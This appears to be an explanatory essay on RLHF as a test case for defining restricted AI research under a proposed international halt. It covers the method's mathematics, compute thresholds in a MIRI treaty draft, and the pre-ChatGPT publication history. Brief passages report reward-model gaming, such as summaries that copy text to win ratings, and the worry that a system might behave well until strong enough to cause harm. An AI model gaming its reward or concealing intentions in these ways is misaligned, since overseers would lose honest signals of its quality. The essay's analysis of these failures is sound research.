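# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case for defining restricted AI research

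## What RLHF is and why research might be restricted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers train the original system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method is useful for tasks such as summarising, where nobody can write down a formula for a good result but most people can tell which of two summaries they would rather read.

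Starting in 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF, first on simulated robots and Atari games and later on language models. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. By mid-2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF on their leading chatbots (Casper, Davies et al., *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

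This history complicates proposals to halt the development of more capable AI by international agreement. Several groups have proposed such a halt, and the more detailed proposals would restrict some research as well as the largest training runs, which requires defining the restricted research. RLHF is a good test case for any proposed rule because it started as safety work and became part of ChatGPT, one of the most successful consumer products ever released. The test is whether the rule would have covered RLHF before ChatGPT came out, and whether restricting it would have been a good idea.

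### How the method works

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It is good at continuing a document but unreliable at doing what a user asks, because those are different tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard method for training a base model to follow instructions. They applied it to OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

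The process started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate chosen example answers. A team of 40 contractors wrote these answers for about 13,000 prompts (the text a user submits). The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. Much of the method's appeal is that ranking answers is usually less work than writing them, since a contractor who could not write a good answer may still recognise one.

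The rankings train the reward model, which predicts how highly a human judge would rate an output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with a language model they had already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and added a final layer that produces a single number, the score. The contractors only said which of two summaries was better, so turning their comparisons into scores takes a little statistics.

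The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, always positive, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, the scores can take any value, positive or negative, and the formula simplifies to

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

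The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a human judge will prefer A about 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

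loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

averaged over all the comparisons. If the contractor did pick A in the example, the loss is about 0.31. If the contractor picked B, it is about 1.31, and training will push the two scores harder to correct the mistake. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues simply shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

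Training a reward model this way assumes that people's preferences sit on one scale with some noise around it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result a useful approximation, which seems about right. Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, give or take 4 points, and that the contractors agreed with the researchers on 77%. So careful judges of a fairly simple task disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs. The reward model treats that disagreement as noise, whether it comes from carelessness or from a real difference in taste.

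The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and developers strengthen whatever behavior earns reward. The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, receives a new prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the complete answer, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human scores the answers during this process. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, using the reward model in place of the contractors.

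That substitution is risky, because the reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it has seen. A policy that trains against it for long enough may drift into strange outputs that score well and that no person would like. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point:

penalised reward = r − β log(π / π_ref).

Here π is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that model. Suppose that training has raised the probability of answer A until the logarithm of π/π_ref is 2, which makes A about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and A's penalised reward is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. With β at 0.5, the penalty would be 1.0 and A's penalised reward would be 0.2, the same as B's if B's probability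 has not changed. There would then be no incentive to favour A any further.

The average of the log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the objective using this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

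### Narrow and broad senses of the term

People use "RLHF" for more than one thing, and a fair amount of the argument about its effects turns on which one they mean.

In the narrow sense, the term covers only the full procedure just described, which Casper and colleagues define as the combination of feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. In the broad sense, it means any training on human ratings. A developer who asks people to rate a model's answers and then fine-tunes the model to imitate the best ones is doing RLHF in this sense, although the method uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote from scratch falls outside even the broad sense because it uses no ratings.

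Researchers use the term even more loosely. *RENEW* (2026) describes RLHF as a class of methods for learning reward functions from human judgements, which leaves out the final stage. It then uses the same mathematics to correct a model of how an environment behaves, so the human judgements train neither a reward function nor a policy. RLHF also has broad origins. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to earlier work on ranking search results, some of which learned from users' clicks. A 2017 restriction on "learning from human preferences" would have covered search engines.

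In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early RLHF work, published a defence of it, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the long dispute that followed in the comments, one commenter argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit (or blame) for ChatGPT's success. A respondent compared two intermediate OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The respondent called the difference modest and guessed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

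What a restriction would have achieved depends on which of them was right about ChatGPT, which is an empirical question. If the reply is correct, a ban on narrow RLHF would have hindered OpenAI little, because a cheaper substitute was available. A ban on RLHF in the broad sense would also have blocked part of that substitute, wherever ratings were used to select the training examples, but it would have covered a lot of ordinary product work too. A claim that some definition "would have caught RLHF" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which sense of RLHF is meant.

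### Why a cap on computing power leaves a gap

Proposals to restrict research are unusual, and most of the people who make them do so reluctantly. The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt to the development of superintelligence would fail without such restrictions.

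The draft agreement's main restriction is a limit on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would have prohibited its training run.

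Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the finished systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they count operations as a proxy. This proxy becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, by a factor of about three each year on the historical estimate that the draft relies on. A level of ability that takes 10^24 FLOP on the day of signing would take 10^22 a little over four years later. Anyone could then train such a model without telling the authorities, using a cluster of 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) for about a week. Three may be too low, since Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60, the same hundredfold reduction would take less than fourteen months.

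Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Jumps like this give regulators little warning, so they are harder to plan for than a steady trend. Regulators could lower the cap after each jump, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

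The obvious objection is that a separate restriction on research might be unnecessary, because a cap on computation would by itself slow the development of better algorithms if finding them requires large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. The benefit of both depends on scale. On that account, much of what looked like a steady flow of clever ideas was a by-product of growing budgets, and it would stop if the budgets stopped growing.

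A survey of individual innovations suggests the opposite. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used to develop each. A cap set at the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight high-end chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft.

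These findings conflict less than they appear to, since an idea can take little compute to discover and still help only at large scale. Barnett's count also leaves out failed experiments and most of the work of confirming that ideas hold up in large models. Many ideas that succeed in small trials disappoint in large ones, and researchers under a cap would have trouble telling which. A cap would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, perhaps by a lot, but it seems unlikely to slow it enough. Even if it halved the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold gap would close in about eleven years, and Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that might last for decades. Their case for limiting research holds even if progress is much slower than estimated, at least for a long halt. It is much weaker for a pause of a year or two, unless the higher estimates of progress are right.

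This evidence does not cover RLHF, because Barnett left out everything that happens after pretraining. He noted that such methods have generally needed much less computation, though this may be changing. If RLHF did need less, a cap on computation would have restricted research on it even less than research on the inventions he counted. It is also unclear how RLHF affects the quantity that worries the treaty's drafters. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This could mean that RLHF reduced the model size needed about a hundredfold, or that it improved the model's behavior without making it more capable.

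The proposal's own literature also doesn't settle which research to restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking compliance with research restrictions but treats the choice of which research to restrict as out of scope. Barnett's 2026 paper also leaves the exact scope aside. The MIRI draft has an article on restricted research that covers, among other things, improvements in the training of general-purpose systems, but it leaves the detailed boundaries to a technical body that does not yet exist.

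### What would count as catching RLHF

Scher and colleagues divide restricted research into two classes. Research in the banned class must stop, and the prohibition is wide: a government that signs may not conduct such work or let anyone in its territory do so, and it may not fund, host, teach or publish it either. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to review by the treaty's research office. (The vocabulary is slippery. Scher's later paper uses "restricted research" for the banned class alone. Here "restricted" covers both.)

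A ban in force from 2017 would have made it illegal for OpenAI to train its summarisation models with RLHF, whereas controls might have let it go ahead much as it did, with some added paperwork. The mechanisms Scher discusses include registering research plans in advance and official review of results before publication. Under either one, a reviewer would have seen RLHF several times before 2022.

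A rule could also lead officials to monitor research without restricting it. The MIRI draft would have each country's agency keep in touch with researchers in areas adjacent to the restricted ones. An official in that role, with no power to delay RLHF, might have written a memo on it and had the file ready when the results grew stronger. The memo would have taken little effort, and a mistaken one would have done almost no harm, whereas a mistaken ban could have deprived safety researchers of one of their main tools. A rule that would be reckless to use for banning research might therefore be quite sensible for deciding what to monitor.

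The rule could take one of three forms. An effect-based definition restricts research according to its actual effect on AI capabilities or the effect that assessors expect. A list-based definition restricts named methods or fields. An intent-based definition restricts or exempts research according to its purpose, so the same experiment might be lawful in a safety team and unlawful in a product team.

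A fair comparison of definitions needs a fixed classification date, the day on which an assessor must classify the research, and should allow only evidence that existed by then. Someone who already knows about ChatGPT can make almost any definition cover RLHF. The same limit applies to the people drafting the definition, since a list from 2018 can name only what its drafters had heard of by then. In discussing the registration of research plans, Scher remarks that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. A test that let the assessor use later evidence would ignore that difficulty.

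Memory is also an unreliable guide here. About two months after ChatGPT's release, in the dispute under Christiano's post, the commenter who blamed RLHF for ChatGPT's success recalled that Christiano had earlier thought so large an effect unlikely, but then admitted he might be misremembering. Such recollections can help to judge whether RLHF was worth doing on balance, since hindsight is welcome on that question. The classification itself must rest on dated papers and statements. An assessor at the end of 2020 may read Stiennon and colleagues on Reddit summaries and ask what the same method would do to a larger model with a wider range of tasks, but may not use the InstructGPT results, which were still more than a year away.

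## What was known about RLHF before ChatGPT

Five main papers on RLHF came out before ChatGPT, the first in June 2017 and the last in April 2022. In all five, researchers were trying to get AI systems to do what people want, and their results grew stronger over time, though unevenly.

Some of the project's internal history was not public at the time. Christiano described it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he wrote after ChatGPT's release. Readers of the earlier papers didn't have his account, but it helps show what an official with access to OpenAI's plans might have learned.

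### Robots and Atari games, 2017

By 2017 reinforcement learning had produced strong results in games, but those results depended on a reward that a programmer could write down. It is hard to see how anyone would write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the written reward with one learned from people. Their system showed a person two video clips of its own behavior, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the system trained to earn a higher reward from the model, and people compared new clips as the behavior changed.

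Training with human feedback took surprisingly little human effort. Contractors with a sentence or two of instructions spent three to five seconds on each comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. With human feedback the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, but at the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, so the system got useful feedback long before it could overtake one. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which they had no reward formula for, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

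In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited work on learning from human ratings going back to 2011 and described their contribution as scaling it up to deep learning and much more complex behavior. They estimated that training a system to play an Atari game took about $36 of human labour (five hours at the US minimum wage) and about $25 of computing. They also found a weakness that would recur. When all the human comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. A system playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless identical rallies.

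Christiano and colleagues opened the paper with two motives, safety and usefulness. They cited recent worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and thought that communicating people's real objectives to those systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. They also wrote that removing the need for a written reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and ended by calling their results a step towards practical applications.

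An assessor in 2017 had a fairly direct claim about capabilities from the researchers themselves. If the method worked in general, it would let developers train systems on any task that people could judge but not specify. But the evidence that it did was thin. The experiments used simulated robots and old video games, and none used a language model.

An official who could see OpenAI's plans would have known more. Christiano recalls that in mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with language models based on the LSTM, an older design, and that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He still planned to finish a proper language version in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year he hoped to have a first prototype of amplification, a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Both estimates, by his own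 account, were about 2.5 times too optimistic. A duty to register research plans would therefore have told an official about RLHF for language models five years before ChatGPT, but the official would also have learned of the failed trial and could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work.

### Summaries, 2019 and 2020

The language version took until September 2019. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team on it in 2018. The team had to build much of the infrastructure for training and running large language models, because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. Such infrastructure can serve other projects too, and an assessor who looks only at methods would easily miss this contribution.

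The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the easier experiments, the model continued a passage from a novel, and contractors chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. With only 5,000 of these choices, the tuned model beat the original in 88% of comparisons for happiness and 86% for description, and collecting four times as much data made no clear difference.

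Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. Contractors then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. Taken at face value, these figures would mean a small 2019 language model summarised far better than people.

The RLHF models, which the researchers called "smart copiers", had learned to copy whole sentences from the text. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Contractors slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text, choosing them over the models' summaries for 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles. A sentence copied from an article is usually true to it. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each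 dataset, they judged 26 of the RLHF summaries to be accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words, and they suspected that contractors had checked mainly for copying, and rewarded it, because it was quick to check.

Asking people which output they prefer can be a misleading way to measure capabilities, because a 96% win rate over human writers can come from a trick that three lines of code would do better. The researchers' remedy was better data rather than a better algorithm. On both the style and the summary tasks, contractors and researchers picked the same best option out of four less than half the time, while pairs of researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

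Ziegler and colleagues also described an accident in which a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting away from normal language. The model stayed fluent but learned to produce the opposite of what the contractors wanted. Their instructions were to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up the next morning, the model was producing nothing else. An assessor could have taken this as evidence that RLHF can steer a model strongly, whether or not the developer intended the direction.

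In their conclusion, Ziegler and colleagues called this line of work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". For capability, they singled out dialogue, where it is hard even to define the goal without a human taking part. For safety, they argued that several proposals for supervising more advanced systems depend on people and models communicating in natural language. They released code, a smaller trained model and some of the human labels. Another group published a similar method for summarising news at about the same time, so by late 2019 OpenAI was not the only group working on the idea.

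Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. A year after the copying result, Stiennon and colleagues had largely solved the problem. They sent comparisons to contractors in large batches instead of a live stream, trained the contractors carefully, and stayed in close contact with them. They also used bigger models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

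This time the model did write summaries. People preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. Contractors who scored summaries from 1 to 7 gave a 7 to 45% of the larger model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones, which came from the Reddit posters themselves and were presumably written without much effort. The model was fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, but it also summarized news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained specifically on news.

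Two caveats in the paper limited what readers could conclude from it. When the researchers pushed training too far against an early reward model, the summaries got worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human judgement. The researchers also lacked the money and time to compare RLHF with a supervised model trained on high-quality examples that contractors had spent the same effort writing. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from RLHF and how much from thousands of hours of careful human work. Much of the later argument about RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT concerns a version of this question.

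Stiennon and colleagues were unusually open about where the method could lead, and no earlier paper on it came closer to predicting what ChatGPT would do. They were motivated mainly by the long-term problem of getting AI systems to follow their designers' wishes, but they expected the technique to work for any task where people can compare outputs, and they listed dialogue as the first example. They warned that it could help someone build a manipulative model, and that making machines better at work only people had been able to do would make it more likely that many jobs would be automated.

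At the end of 2020, an assessor could have made a fairly good case for concern. OpenAI had a base model, GPT-3, that followed instructions poorly, and a method that had improved performance on one task by more than a tenfold increase in model size would. If that advantage carried over to many tasks at once, the combination would be commercially valuable. This was very uncertain, because the one task was summarising Reddit posts, which is narrow and has a fairly clear standard of quality. A model that could do only that would pose little threat.

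Christiano recalls polishing the 2020 result at OpenAI until it seemed "production-ready", after which some members of the team started applying it to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which split off into a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original team. The InstructGPT paper came out a year and a half after the summarisation paper. In between, an assessor could have read a 2021 paper on summarising whole books with RLHF, but would have found little sign in the published research that the method was being applied to products.

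### General-purpose assistants, early 2022

In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues showed that the advantage carried over. Their best-known result is that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, but they also compared models of equal size. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points) over plain GPT-3. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. The prompt closed a fair part of the gap without any training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some of the abilities that customers found lacking.

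The researchers ranked GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers above the prompted GPT-3 and below the RLHF model, which beat it about 73% of the time. The quality of the examples also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and both versions did worse than the one trained on contractors' answers. Those collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, whereas over half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

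Some evidence suggests that these preferences were not another case of contractors rewarding a trick. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt and people can check that it does, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could also follow instructions about computer code and in other languages, although its training examples were more than 96% English and included little code.

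But RLHF made the model worse on several standard benchmarks: two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with better behavior. They reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning stage. The model then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed on the other three. The larger RLHF models answered a set of misleading questions more truthfully than GPT-3, while the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

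An assessor in March 2022 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about RLHF depending on the measure used. RLHF had made GPT-3 a little less capable on the usual academic tests, but judging by people's ratings of its answers to real customers' requests, it had improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size had. The ratings were the better guide to commercial value, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on the alignment of existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models". They presented this as good news for safety, reasoning that companies would adopt an alignment method only if it cost them little.

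InstructGPT was more obedient than GPT-3, but that did not always make it safer. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues considered its willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. Research and product had also become hard to separate by then. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, where a recurring notice told them the company could use their data to train further models.

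In April 2022 a second company, Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published similar work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used RLHF to train a general assistant, collecting new human feedback and updating its models about once a week. The paper reports that this training improved performance on almost all the language benchmarks used, and that it combined well with training in specialised skills such as writing Python code.

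That result is hard to reconcile with the view that RLHF simply trades ability for good behavior. The two companies used different models, data and tests, so the papers don't strictly contradict each other, but an assessor who had concluded in March that RLHF slightly reduces capabilities would have had to reconsider in April. By then it was also clear that RLHF did not depend on one company's decisions, although the overlap in staff makes Anthropic a weak example of independent discovery.

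### The models OpenAI sold in 2022

An assessor would have found the products harder to judge than the papers. OpenAI sold models under names such as text-davinci-002, and for most of 2022 outsiders didn't know exactly how it had trained them. Many assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model like those in the InstructGPT paper. One outside researcher attributed some of its odd behavior to RLHF and later had to withdraw the explanation.

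The explanation was wrong because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a simpler procedure, which it disclosed in an index of its models at about the time ChatGPT came out. It had fine-tuned the model to imitate answers written by people and answers from its own models that human raters had given 7 out of 7. This procedure, which OpenAI called FeedME, counts as RLHF only in the broad sense.

The next model, text-davinci-003, appeared in late November 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes it as a true RLHF model, which OpenAI trained with the full procedure. (Scale AI is a data-labelling company that had supplied some of OpenAI's contractors.) A difference in quality between the two models could have come from something other than RLHF in the narrow sense. OpenAI cautioned in its index that models trained by the same method might have used different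 data, and there is no public account of everything else that changed between the two.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November. OpenAI said it had trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, with RLHF. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT but changed the data, mainly by adding conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI did not publish the amount of data, the computation used or the results of any comparison with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can say with much confidence how good ChatGPT would have been without reinforcement learning.

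As far as OpenAI has disclosed, its main commercial models did not use the full RLHF procedure until eight months after the InstructGPT paper. A regulator who waited for RLHF to appear in a major product before classifying it would have had a few days to act before ChatGPT's release.

### How much computation RLHF used

The proposal to cap training computation gives another way to look at the same record, since a cap might have covered RLHF without anyone having to classify it. Ouyang and colleagues reported their costs in petaflop/s-days. One of these is the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second:

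10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original training | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning of the same model | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 |

The reinforcement learning run took about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3. Counted on its own, it used roughly half of the 10^22 operations at which monitoring starts under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

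Whether InstructGPT's RLHF training would have escaped monitoring depends on how the base model's training is counted. The draft sets its thresholds by total training computation. If that total includes the training of the base model, GPT-3, InstructGPT used about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, well inside the band that requires approval and monitoring. But GPT-3 was already in that band, and RLHF added less than 2% to the total. If GPT-3 instead counts as a model that predates the agreement, a separate cap of 10^23 operations on further training applies, and the RLHF run would have used about a twentieth of it. The draft's limits on computation would not have prohibited the run under either count.

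The smallest InstructGPT model would probably not have been monitored. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters when models learn from the same amount of text, so a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would have taken about 2.3 × 10^21 operations. Even with fine-tuning, the total should have been well under 10^22. A developer could have built a model from scratch whose answers people preferred to those of GPT-3, without notifying anyone. The developer would still have needed the human comparisons, which a limit on computation doesn't restrict.

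Earlier experiments used even less compute. The Atari runs of 2017 took about a day on a single graphics card, or less than 10^18 operations. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning. That is under 3 × 10^21 operations even at a sustained 10^14 per second, a generous assumption for most chips of the time. From the first experiment to InstructGPT, no published OpenAI run of the reinforcement learning stage would have crossed the monitoring threshold by itself.

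### The evidence at each classification date

How any rule classifies RLHF depends on when someone applies it. The four dates below fall after the main changes in the evidence. The second column lists what an assessor could have known from published work. The third lists what OpenAI knew but had not published, which matters for rules that require developers to disclose their plans.

| Classification date | Public evidence | Known inside OpenAI | Reasonable inference at the time |
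|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons per task and Atari systems with 5,500 per game. | A first prototype with language models had failed, but Christiano planned another. | RLHF might open up many tasks that have no written reward. Its value for language was unknown. |
| End of 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues changed a model's style with 5,000 comparisons but got summaries that were mostly copied. Stiennon and colleagues then beat a supervised summariser ten times larger. | The method seemed ready for production, and some of the team had turned to products. | RLHF would probably help with dialogue and other language products. Nobody had shown that it worked across many tasks at once. |
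| End of April 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, with losses on some benchmarks. Bai and colleagues reported gains on almost all of theirs. | OpenAI knew which of its commercial models used RLHF and which used simpler methods. | RLHF made general assistants much more useful to customers. Its effect on underlying ability was unclear. |
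| 29 November 2022 | The same papers, plus text-davinci-003, a commercial model trained with full RLHF. | ChatGPT was ready for release. | More assistants of this kind were likely to follow soon. Nothing in the papers indicated how the public would respond. |

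## Did RLHF research speed up AI, and was it worth it?

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. He was responding to other people who worry about advanced AI and who argued that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. His most persistent critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

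Both men thought that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe and saw faster progress as mainly harmful. They disagreed about how much RLHF had sped up AI and what benefits it had brought.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano never expected RLHF to make very powerful AI safe. He expected simple versions to run into problems, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it was strong enough to do serious harm. But many of the proposed remedies, including debate and recursive reward modelling, have the same basic structure as RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate harder work. Both schemes require a system that can learn from scarce and expensive human judgements, and Christiano recalls that before 2017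 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical. They therefore took little interest in the deeper problems that would appear if it worked.

Christiano gave several other reasons for starting with the basic method. A researcher who wants to fix a speculative flaw in RLHF will persuade few colleagues if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Building it also helps to set priorities. Christiano thought that much of the earlier alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) was necessary only if learning from human judgements took an impractical amount of data, and the 2017 experiments, which used $36 of labour per Atari game, suggested that it didn't. He also wanted safety researchers to get practice at making things work. He complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work when some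 were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

Christiano argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress should be small, because they were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought delay was worth less than it seemed. If AI products stay clumsy, people underestimate the models underneath, and spending jumps once somebody fixes the problem, so progress is slower now but faster and more abrupt later. He would rather that the first AI able to transform the economy cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who had already spent $10 billion would have less room to increase spending suddenly. Extra years with weak systems were also less valuable to him because he expected most of the useful safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous ones.

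This argument about stored-up progress, usually called the overhang argument, assumes that someone will eventually close the gap between what models can do and what products offer. That was a fair assumption for one researcher deciding what to work on in 2017. The argument is weaker against an international halt, which would also try to prevent the later catch-up, but it would apply fully again if the halt collapsed.

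In a footnote he added long after publishing the post, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much he had sped up AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since a few tenths of a percent of four years is roughly three to six days.

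### How much ChatGPT accelerated AI

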